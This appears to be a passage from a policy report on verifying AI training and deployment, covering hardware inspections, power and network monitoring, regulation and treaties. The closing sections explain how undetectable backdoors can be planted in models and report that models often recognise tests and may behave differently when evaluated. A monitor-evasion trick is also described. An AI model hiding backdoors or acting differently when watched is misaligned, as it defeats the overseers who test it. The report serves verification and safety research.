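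Smaller runs take far more inspections. Shavit gives these figures for H100 chips, a run of one year and a 90% chance of detection:

| Computation in the run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

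The second column of figures matters if several companies each contribute a few chips to a joint run, perhaps on their government's orders. Inspectors would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimates that if that stock were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

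The arithmetic is the strongest part of the proposal, but it assumes that one logged fragment is enough to prove a violation. That depends on solving problems that Shavit leaves open. The verifier needs a transcript test that doesn't rest on heuristics. The logging software has to locate the weights in memory and distinguish training from climate simulations and other work that runs on the same chips. Until software can make that distinction, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner agrees to have monitored, and the owner could hide a training run on the others.

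### Making the declared work add up

A verifier who can't rely on software inside the chips can try to account for how the chips' time was used, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The verifier works out how much computing the chips in a data center could have done and how much the declared jobs needed, then asks about the difference. It has to confirm the declared jobs separately, for example by re-running samples, because an owner could otherwise hide a training run by declaring jobs that never ran.

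A hypothetical data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The owner declares a training run of 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips never reach their theoretical peak, so the verifier assumes that a competent developer gets 50% of it, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. At that rate, the declared run would take 5.8 million chip-hours, leaving 1.4 million, about a fifth of the total, unaccounted for.

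The owner may have used that fifth for something else. Or it may have trained honestly at 40% of peak performance, in which case the declared run used all the available time. Baker and colleagues report that the share of peak performance a job achieves varies from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. They suggest estimating the best achievable share for each job more accurately, and even helping honest owners reach it.

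The uncertainty grows with the size of the site. In a cluster of 100,000 such chips, a fifth of the capacity over a year is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a very large hidden run. Accounting by chip-hours alone therefore works best on small clusters, where the margin of error is too small to conceal a run worth hiding.

An owner can also inflate the declared work by claiming to have run the same job twice, or by submitting code with pointless calculations that it never carried out. The verifier can look for duplicates and compare intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues consider the pointless calculations hard to detect.

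A verifier can also estimate the total by measuring electricity use and converting it into operations. The conversion is imprecise because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that a power meter narrows hidden computation only to a range. The lowest energy measured in the paper was 0.51 picojoules per operation. At that rate, an unexplained 1% of the electricity at a 100-megawatt site could power up to 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year. The true limit would be lower, because the 0.51 figure comes from 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, which computes nothing useful. The measurements also come from a single device, whereas a meter at a real site would include the electricity used by cooling and lost in power conversion.

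### Taps on the network

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use taps on the cables between machines to check that a proof describes a run that actually happened. To rule out hidden training runs, the taps would also have to show that no other run took place.

Baker and colleagues describe two places to install taps that record a cluster's data traffic. Taps between individual chips would record nearly everything, but those connections carry around a terabyte per second, and their designs are proprietary. Taps between servers would handle only about a tenth of that and are easier to fit, but they miss the traffic inside each server. Even a tap between servers would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample. Nobody yet has a method for concluding from such a sample that the cluster ran only the declared program.

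Taps of this kind expose the most valuable secrets, because weights and training data pass through the cables. The analysis would therefore have to run on machines that both sides control, and if the chips encrypt their traffic, the owner would have to supply the keys to those machines.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose moving the taps to the edge of the data center. Their device would hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and examine it in a confidential facility. The device would also remove signals hidden in message timing and headers. Passive splitters in the optical fibers would copy the traffic, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

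This design does not observe the inside of the data center. An owner could still train a forbidden model there but would have trouble sending it out over the cables. Guards would have to stop people from carrying disks out. The owner could also still use the model inside the building if its answers passed as ordinary traffic. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had a specification and expected a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

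A cruder option is to limit the speed of data transfer between chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow such limits, because training needs fast links and much inference doesn't. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any of the data.

### Sensors on the power supply

Power sensors have had the most testing. The verifier can attach them from outside and doesn't have to trust the chip. Their coarse readings also reveal comparatively little, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as an advantage when countries fear for their commercial secrets. But the rhythm of a training run's power use depends on the model's size and on how the developer divides the work, so even a power trace gives competitors some clues.

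In earlier experiments, researchers used examples to teach software to recognise training. The software did well on ordinary training, but one such classifier detected only 43% of cases when the operator used a disguise that was not in its examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the chip's supply current during the declared work, which in this study was answering requests and standing idle, and software flags anything that looks different.

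Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including those where the training was disguised in one of five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

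The weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's own machine. The monitor scores every stretch for strangeness and sets its alarm limit so that 5% of the reference stretches lie above it. If the operator trains during about 5% of the recording, those stretches take up the top 5%, and the limit rises to the level of training. In Kimpson's test, 18 stretches of training among 358, or 90 seconds in total, made one kind of hidden training undetectable. The monitor raised no alarm on declared work, so the verifier had no sign of a fault. Running some ordinary training as a test didn't reveal the problem either, because the monitor still detected it.

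Leaving a declared activity out of the whole reference is less dangerous. A monitor that had never recorded an idle chip raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, and an inspector would soon notice.

These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector. Large sites have tens of thousands of chips, and fitting a probe to each would be a lot of work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) therefore ask what one meter for the whole facility could detect. In large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it. The paper's software tracks the cycle even when its speed changes.

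In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take only two readings a second. Of eight disguises, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked well. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

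No one has yet tried this method on a real data center. It distinguishes training from inference, but it does not distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. At a site that declares only inference, a steady rhythm is suspicious. At a site with a large declared training run, the meter would register a rhythm anyway, so the verifier would have to show that the readings also contained a second, hidden one.

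The easiest claim to check is that the chips are off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this check as highly feasible within a year, using power readings, knowledge of any backup generators and perhaps thermal images. The draft treaty would use it by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

### Filling the memory

A chip can't train a model it has no room to store. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could send a cluster enough random data to fill its memory and then ask for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it promptly must have stored it.

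For example, eight B200 GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. If the declared model takes one terabyte, the verifier could fill most of the rest with 400 gigabytes of random numbers. Sending them at 100 gigabytes per second would take four seconds. If the machine then returned the numbers and answered questions about the declared weights, it would have little memory left for a second model.

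The memory check would reveal almost nothing about the developer's work except how much memory it needs. But it covers only the moment of the test. A developer could save a hidden run's state to disk, make room for the random data and resume the run afterwards, unless the verifier tested often or also controlled the storage. The machine could also keep the random data in other memory, so the verifier has to require an answer faster than that memory could supply it. The workshop summary listed memory checks as a proposal in May 2026, and neither it nor Baker and colleagues report a test of one.

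### Chips and sites that nobody has registered

All these checks start from a list of chips or buildings. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his framework needs, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The number has grown quickly since. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023, and calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Outside sensors avoid replacement, but using them still requires knowing where the chips are.

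A secret site would need electricity, cooling and builders. Satellites might spot it, though an owner could put it underground or inside a factory. Baker and colleagues place more hope in staff reporting violations. Published contributor lists named 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, any of whom could have reported one. This protection depends on how loyal the staff are and how closely they are watched, and it will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

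Developers can also spread a run over many sites. The 3,170 chips in the example above could sit in 32 buildings with about 100 chips each, and a rule that covers only clusters of thousands of chips would not apply to any of them. Shavit's inspections would still work, because they sample chips from the register regardless of location. Meters and taps would miss the run if the verifier had installed them only at large sites.

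The register would also miss consumer graphics cards. They exchange data much more slowly than AI chips (64 gigabytes per second for one popular card, against 900 for the H100), which makes large training runs slow and expensive. But reinforcement learning needs less communication, and INTELLECT-2 already used replies from computers that its organisers didn't control. If thousands of ordinary computers could train an advanced model efficiently, Baker and colleagues expect checks on AI chips to lose much of their value, and the verifier would depend on informants.

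### Thresholds that lose their force

A rule that applies above a fixed amount of computation covers less every year, because developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

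Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute how widely this applies. They attribute most of the gain to a few changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They find that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests. That would help a verifier, since a hidden developer has to work on a small scale, but it also makes it risky to project any steady rate into the future.

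The difference between these rates has a large effect on the number of inspections. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the verifier wants to keep catching anyone with 100,000 chips who trains a model with that ability:

| Time for the required computation to halve | Computation needed after three years | Inspections a year (76 today) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 450 |
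| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,700 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 11,000 |

These figures use Shavit's formula and assume the chips stay the same. Faster chips would raise the figures further, because a hidden run would need fewer chips.

### Is it enough to cover the largest runs?

Shavit and Baker et al. both answer this by proposing that a verifier watch only the runs near the frontier, where new abilities first appear. They don't expect to keep those abilities out of reach forever, so society would use the time before the abilities spread to prepare its defences. The threshold could rise along with the largest runs, which would keep the number of inspections small.

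How much time this gains depends on the gap between the frontier and the threshold. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, a hidden developer has to wait until matching that run's ability takes a tenth of the computation. If the computation needed halves every eight months, the wait is about 27 months. The interval given by Ho and colleagues implies a range of 17 to 47 months. If the threshold also doubled every year to keep pace with the frontier, the wait would shrink from 27 months to 16. A hidden developer might need longer, since it would have to learn the newer methods first.

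So the reply works for dangers that a year or two of preparation can reduce, such as software flaws that companies can find and repair. It works less well for an ability that stays dangerous however long people have known about it. The verifier would then have to keep the threshold fixed or lower it, and accept the growing number of inspections. Baker and colleagues mention the costly alternative of slowing the gains themselves by limiting chip production and perhaps large experiments on new training methods.

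## What could regulators and treaties do with such proofs?

A rule about AI development has little force unless someone can check compliance and has the power to act when a check fails. The table shows how today's evidence applies to five rules that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed.

| Rule | What the developer must prove | Evidence available today | Who could act when proof is missing |
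|---|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above a compute threshold | The declared total is correct, and no undeclared run exceeded the threshold | For declared runs, retraining random segments from the transcript. For hidden runs, only rough accounting of chip time | A regulator, by demanding documents or imposing a fine |
| Serve only the evaluated model | The weights behind the answers match the commitment made at the evaluation | Re-running random replies, or attestation if the verifier trusts whoever houses the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs for short texts and integer copies | The regulator that required the evaluation, by suspending the service or ordering a new test |
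| Exclude certain data | The committed dataset doesn't contain the data, and training used nothing else | Absence proofs for exact copies. Full replay for small models. For large models, tests that miss small additions | A court or data protection authority, by ordering the developer to open the dataset |
| Get approval before training | The run followed the approved plan and began after the approval | A dated commitment to the plan, then checks on random segments | The approving authority, or a cloud company that withholds its chips |
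| Observe an agreed pause | No covered training took place on any chip | Power readings for known chips that are switched off. Nothing reliable for unknown sites | The other parties, by demanding an inspection and, if that fails, ending their own pause |

The rule about the evaluated model is the most practical of the five. The developer can commit to the weights at the time of the test, and an auditor with access to them can later re-run a sample of logged replies. But a rule that covers only public services leaves out models a developer uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To cover internal use, the developer would have to commit to each checkpoint before using it, and evaluators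 would have to test more than the final one.

If a developer needs approval before training, a dated commitment can show that the plan existed on a certain day, but the developer might have started training weeks earlier. The seed rule of Choi and colleagues suggests a remedy, which is for the authority to pick the random number that goes into the seed and reveal it only with the approval. The developer then could not know the starting weights or the data order beforehand. A verifier could recompute both, retrain the first segment and conclude that the run began after the approval.

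The developer could still have trained similar models earlier to find good settings. Large runs also rarely go exactly as planned, so developers need a way to commit to an amendment before making a change such as adjusting the learning rate halfway through. Otherwise, many runs by honest developers would violate their approval.

A regulator can treat missing proof as a violation only if honest developers can almost always supply it. Any provider can log its replies, but one with older chips can't produce an attestation. The draft treaty would require owners to switch off chips that can't be verified, so owners would bear all the consequences when the technology to verify them is missing. States might accept that in an emergency, but it would be disproportionate for a rule about copyrighted articles.

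### A threshold that developers measure themselves

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has additional duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, demand documents and evaluate the model. But the provider counts the FLOP, and the Act doesn't require it to publish a commitment or keep a training transcript.

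An outsider would have trouble correcting a false count. Suppose the Commission learned that a developer had used 5 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, that would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer ran the chips at 40% of peak, the run took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was exempt, but at 60% it took 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and was not. The Commission would need the transcript to find out which figure was right.

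Even a correct count of training computation may be a poor measure of what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU threshold, a revoked US order that required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the UK's non-binding approach, and finds that none imposes duties based on the computation a model uses when answering. Ansari cites four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more computation on each answer. In his illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. Such a model could stay below the threshold even if its developer proved the exact training total. Ansari therefore considers thresholds useful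 for a first selection of models but insufficient on their own.

### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor each year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

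According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols. The audit covers the law's requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

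The law firm Cooley (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from self-reported compliance to third-party verification. An outside auditor will write the final report, but will still rely largely on records that the developer made and kept. A developer that has not committed to its logs in advance could alter them before the audit. An auditor could perhaps argue that commitments and training transcripts are among the "reasonably necessary" materials, but the developer can hand over only what it has saved.

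On 9 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems. According to the California State Senate, the framework is voluntary and flexible, and takes effect on 1 January under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A March 2026 version of the bill, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises, banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and had the agency handle reports of misconduct.

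Other governments may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license verification organizations, which large developers would hire. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

For now, US federal oversight is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that commits the companies to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by the board. Business Standard's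 *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI in early February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began in October with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's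 findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much this exception matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing, so readers know how far they have to take METR's word.

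OpenAI announced its own programme with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their own training or control. METR will carry out two assessments, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

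Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

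The published accounts of these laws and pledges mention no cryptographic evidence. The auditors and evaluators rely on documents, interviews and access to systems. Cryptographic commitments would be easy to add and would make some of this access more reliable. For example, OpenAI lets its assessors examine model checkpoints. If OpenAI had committed to the weights it uses internally and logged the model's replies, an assessor could regenerate a few of those replies to confirm that OpenAI had provided the right checkpoint.

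Anthropic could publish a cryptographic commitment to METR's unredacted report. Readers would learn nothing from it now, but a court that later obtained the report could confirm that nobody had changed it since. Someone would still have to read the hidden text to judge whether a redaction was justified.

### Agreements between states

States can't count on a court to order another state to open its records, so an agreement between them depends more heavily on evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assesses several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centers almost as efficiently as in one, algorithms improve quickly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work.

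| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

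The fourth row covers compute thresholds, approvals and pauses. Harack and colleagues propose to verify such rules like this:

1. Each data center produces commitments to the code, weights and data of its computations. The chips' own confidential computing features can do this, or special devices on the network can.
2. Both states inspect the hardware in all the data centers involved and then monitor it continuously, so that neither can bypass it.
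3. The state under inspection sends the actual data to a neutral data center, which the parties have built and secured together and whose contents neither can read.
4. Software in the neutral data center confirms that the data match the commitments and tests whether the computations followed the rules. The other state can keep some of its tests secret.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

The network devices could be ready sooner than new chips. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce them in as little as several months, since factories can make them with older technology that both sides can examine. They also suggest using both in parallel, so that a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat two systems built on different hardware.

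A "yes" in the last column depends on many conditions. Nobody has built a neutral data center of this kind, and Harack and colleagues say it is still unclear how well confidential computing resists the most sophisticated attacks and how to keep owners from tampering with local hardware. They would rely partly on satellites and intelligence services to find undeclared sites. They also expect computations to remain largely unverifiable unless governments pay for the infrastructure.

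### Does every gain in assurance expose a secret?

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, takes a less hopeful view, based on the history of arms control. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could provide assurance when seismologists could not distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

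The article applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. To check that a run stayed below its limit, the monitors might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training itself. They could work out from the answers how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

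Collecting less information doesn't fully solve the problem. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring data and power use. A state also has to consider what better AI systems might infer from the same reports in ten years. But if it withholds information to protect itself, the other side will doubt its compliance more, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. The article's central claim is that easing one of these problems can make another worse.

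For declared runs, privacy-preserving designs weaken this argument considerably. Suppose the neutral data center issues one answer a month, either "all declared runs complied" or "at least one did not". Each answer carries at most one bit, so the other state receives no more than 12 bits a year, and the answers don't show how many runs took place. The verification software could check ten times as many training steps, which would increase assurance without releasing any more information. The drawback is that a violation might go unnoticed for a month.

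The design also meets much of the article's filterability requirement, that the inspected party can verify what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. Both states can review the program that produces the answer. The verifier's secret tests are an exception, and one might be written to extract information instead of checking a rule. The permitted output therefore has to be very narrow, and Harack and colleagues call for research on how to show that a secret test does only what its owner claims.

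Coverage is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The other state needs to know that the list of chips is complete, and cryptography can't hide a data center from someone who has to confirm that it exists. Registers, power meters and site visits reveal how much computing power a state has and where. Harack and colleagues propose research into data centers in containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moves them to a secret location, but this remains an idea. A single breach of the neutral data center could also expose both states' most valuable secrets.

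So the arms-control argument applies mainly to the search for hidden runs. The article also argues, more fundamentally, that a state has no reason to warn its rivals if it expects a small lead in AI to give it lasting dominance. No technical design can solve this problem, however well the agreement protects the state's secrets.

### Rules for models in use

Because training thresholds miss much of what makes a model capable, a regulator might prefer rules about how the model is used. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in operation. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. Ansari separately assesses whether that technology is good enough for a regulator.

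In that assessment, the technology works if the company running the model cooperates and the users have low to medium capabilities, but Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the restrictions built into it, though controls on the platform around it may survive.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreeing with the first rater on five and rating the other two one step lower. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to what exists, although they are based on documents from four vendors and not on attacks against working systems. On this evidence, a national regulator could begin writing rules for commercial services now, but parties to a treaty could not rely on these mechanisms to check what a government does with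 its own models.

### Who runs the verifier, and who pays?

In Illinois, developers will hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by NDTV consider a threat to independence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners. A closer equivalent would be for a regulator to assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

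Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. Such conditions matter most when the verifier has to see secrets, as it does when re-running replies or retraining segments. The choice of verifier matters less with a zero-knowledge proof, because the regulator, a rival company and a foreign government can all check the same file with their own software.

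Developers would pay most of the cost of such proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that challenging a $100 million run would cost $7–14 million. That may be acceptable for the few largest runs, but requiring similar proofs for every fine-tuning job would drive out small developers.

Regulators need a procedure for handling false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 services, 1% of which have secretly swapped their model. If the test catches 95% of the swaps and wrongly flags 1% of honest services, the regulator gets 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If it fined services after a single alarm, it would punish more honest services than dishonest ones. If it instead repeated the test on fresh replies from each flagged service, about 90 correct alarms and one false alarm would remain.

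This works only if the two errors are independent. A service whose new software rounds numbers differently would fail both tests, so the second test should use the same type of chip and software as the service. If the parties still disagree about a computation they can reproduce exactly, they can narrow the dispute to a single operation, as Verde does, and have a neutral party repeat it.

Rules for training runs need to allow for hardware faults. If a run of 100,000 steps contains 1,000 unreported errors, each in a different step, a verifier who fully checks 1,000 random steps will find about ten faulty ones even though nobody cheated. A rule could allow isolated failures at the rate expected of the hardware and require an inspection if there are more. A careful developer could hide a few changes within this allowance, so the regulator would have to set it as low as honest developers can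 meet.

Software can't settle every case, and Harack and colleagues ask whether people should step in when automated checks give ambiguous results. If a company and a regulator disagree about access, a court can decide how much is fair. A state might deliberately raise a false alarm to get its inspectors into a rival's data center. A treaty could limit this with a yearly quota of inspections, and negotiators tried to agree on such a quota in 1963. The parties would also have to agree in advance which violations are serious and how the others may respond.

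## What harms would remain if every proof were sound?

A model could still give dangerous advice or break into someone's computers even if its developer could prove everything discussed so far: which data and procedure produced the weights, how much computation the developer used, that it hid no other runs, and that its public service runs the tested model. A proof that certain weights produced an answer is valid whether the answer is right, wrong or useful to a criminal. Somebody still has to find out how the model behaves by inspecting or testing it, and both methods have known limits.

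### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on sample applications. But the company may have planted a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. They prove two versions of a result, under different assumptions, showing that such a backdoor can escape every efficient test.

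The first version works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a small program that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the program overrides the model's answer. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which digital signatures require anyway. But an inspector who reads the weights might notice the added program.

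In the second version, even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. This result covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. In one such network, each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the input, g and b are random numbers, and g · x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The attacker picks a secret key k and draws the numbers in g so that g · k is always close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which flips its sign. For example, a unit with g · x + b = 0.1 has a value of 0.81. If g · k = 2.5, adding k changes the sum to 2.6 and the value to −0.81. Because every unit's value flips, the model's decision flips too. To distinguish these numbers from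 ordinary random ones, an inspector would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

The company runs the prescribed training program correctly on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training that let the company choose those numbers would be valid for the backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The seed rule of Choi and colleagues would probably also keep a developer from planting a key in the starting weights. A proof of training would expose the first version's signature program, unless the developer had included it in the declared architecture.

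This remedy suits a client who specifies the training and only buys the computation. AI companies, however, design their own training procedures and choose their own data, and a dataset can contain poisoned examples even if the company has cryptographically committed to it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance about backdoors that an attacker plants only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could recover the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically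 hard.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which an auditor with no reason for suspicion usually lacks. It also doesn't cover training texts that the attacker has optimized against a secret key. Verified training with honest randomness would therefore prevent the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, but auditors would still have to search for backdoors planted through the training data.

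### Models that recognise tests

A developer can prove that a model got a certain score on a test, but the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. One reason is that models can often distinguish tests from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Because the models were asked directly, these figures may overstate how well they recognize tests unprompted.

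There is also evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported the same year that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% as training went on. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activations.

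A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed after researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition.

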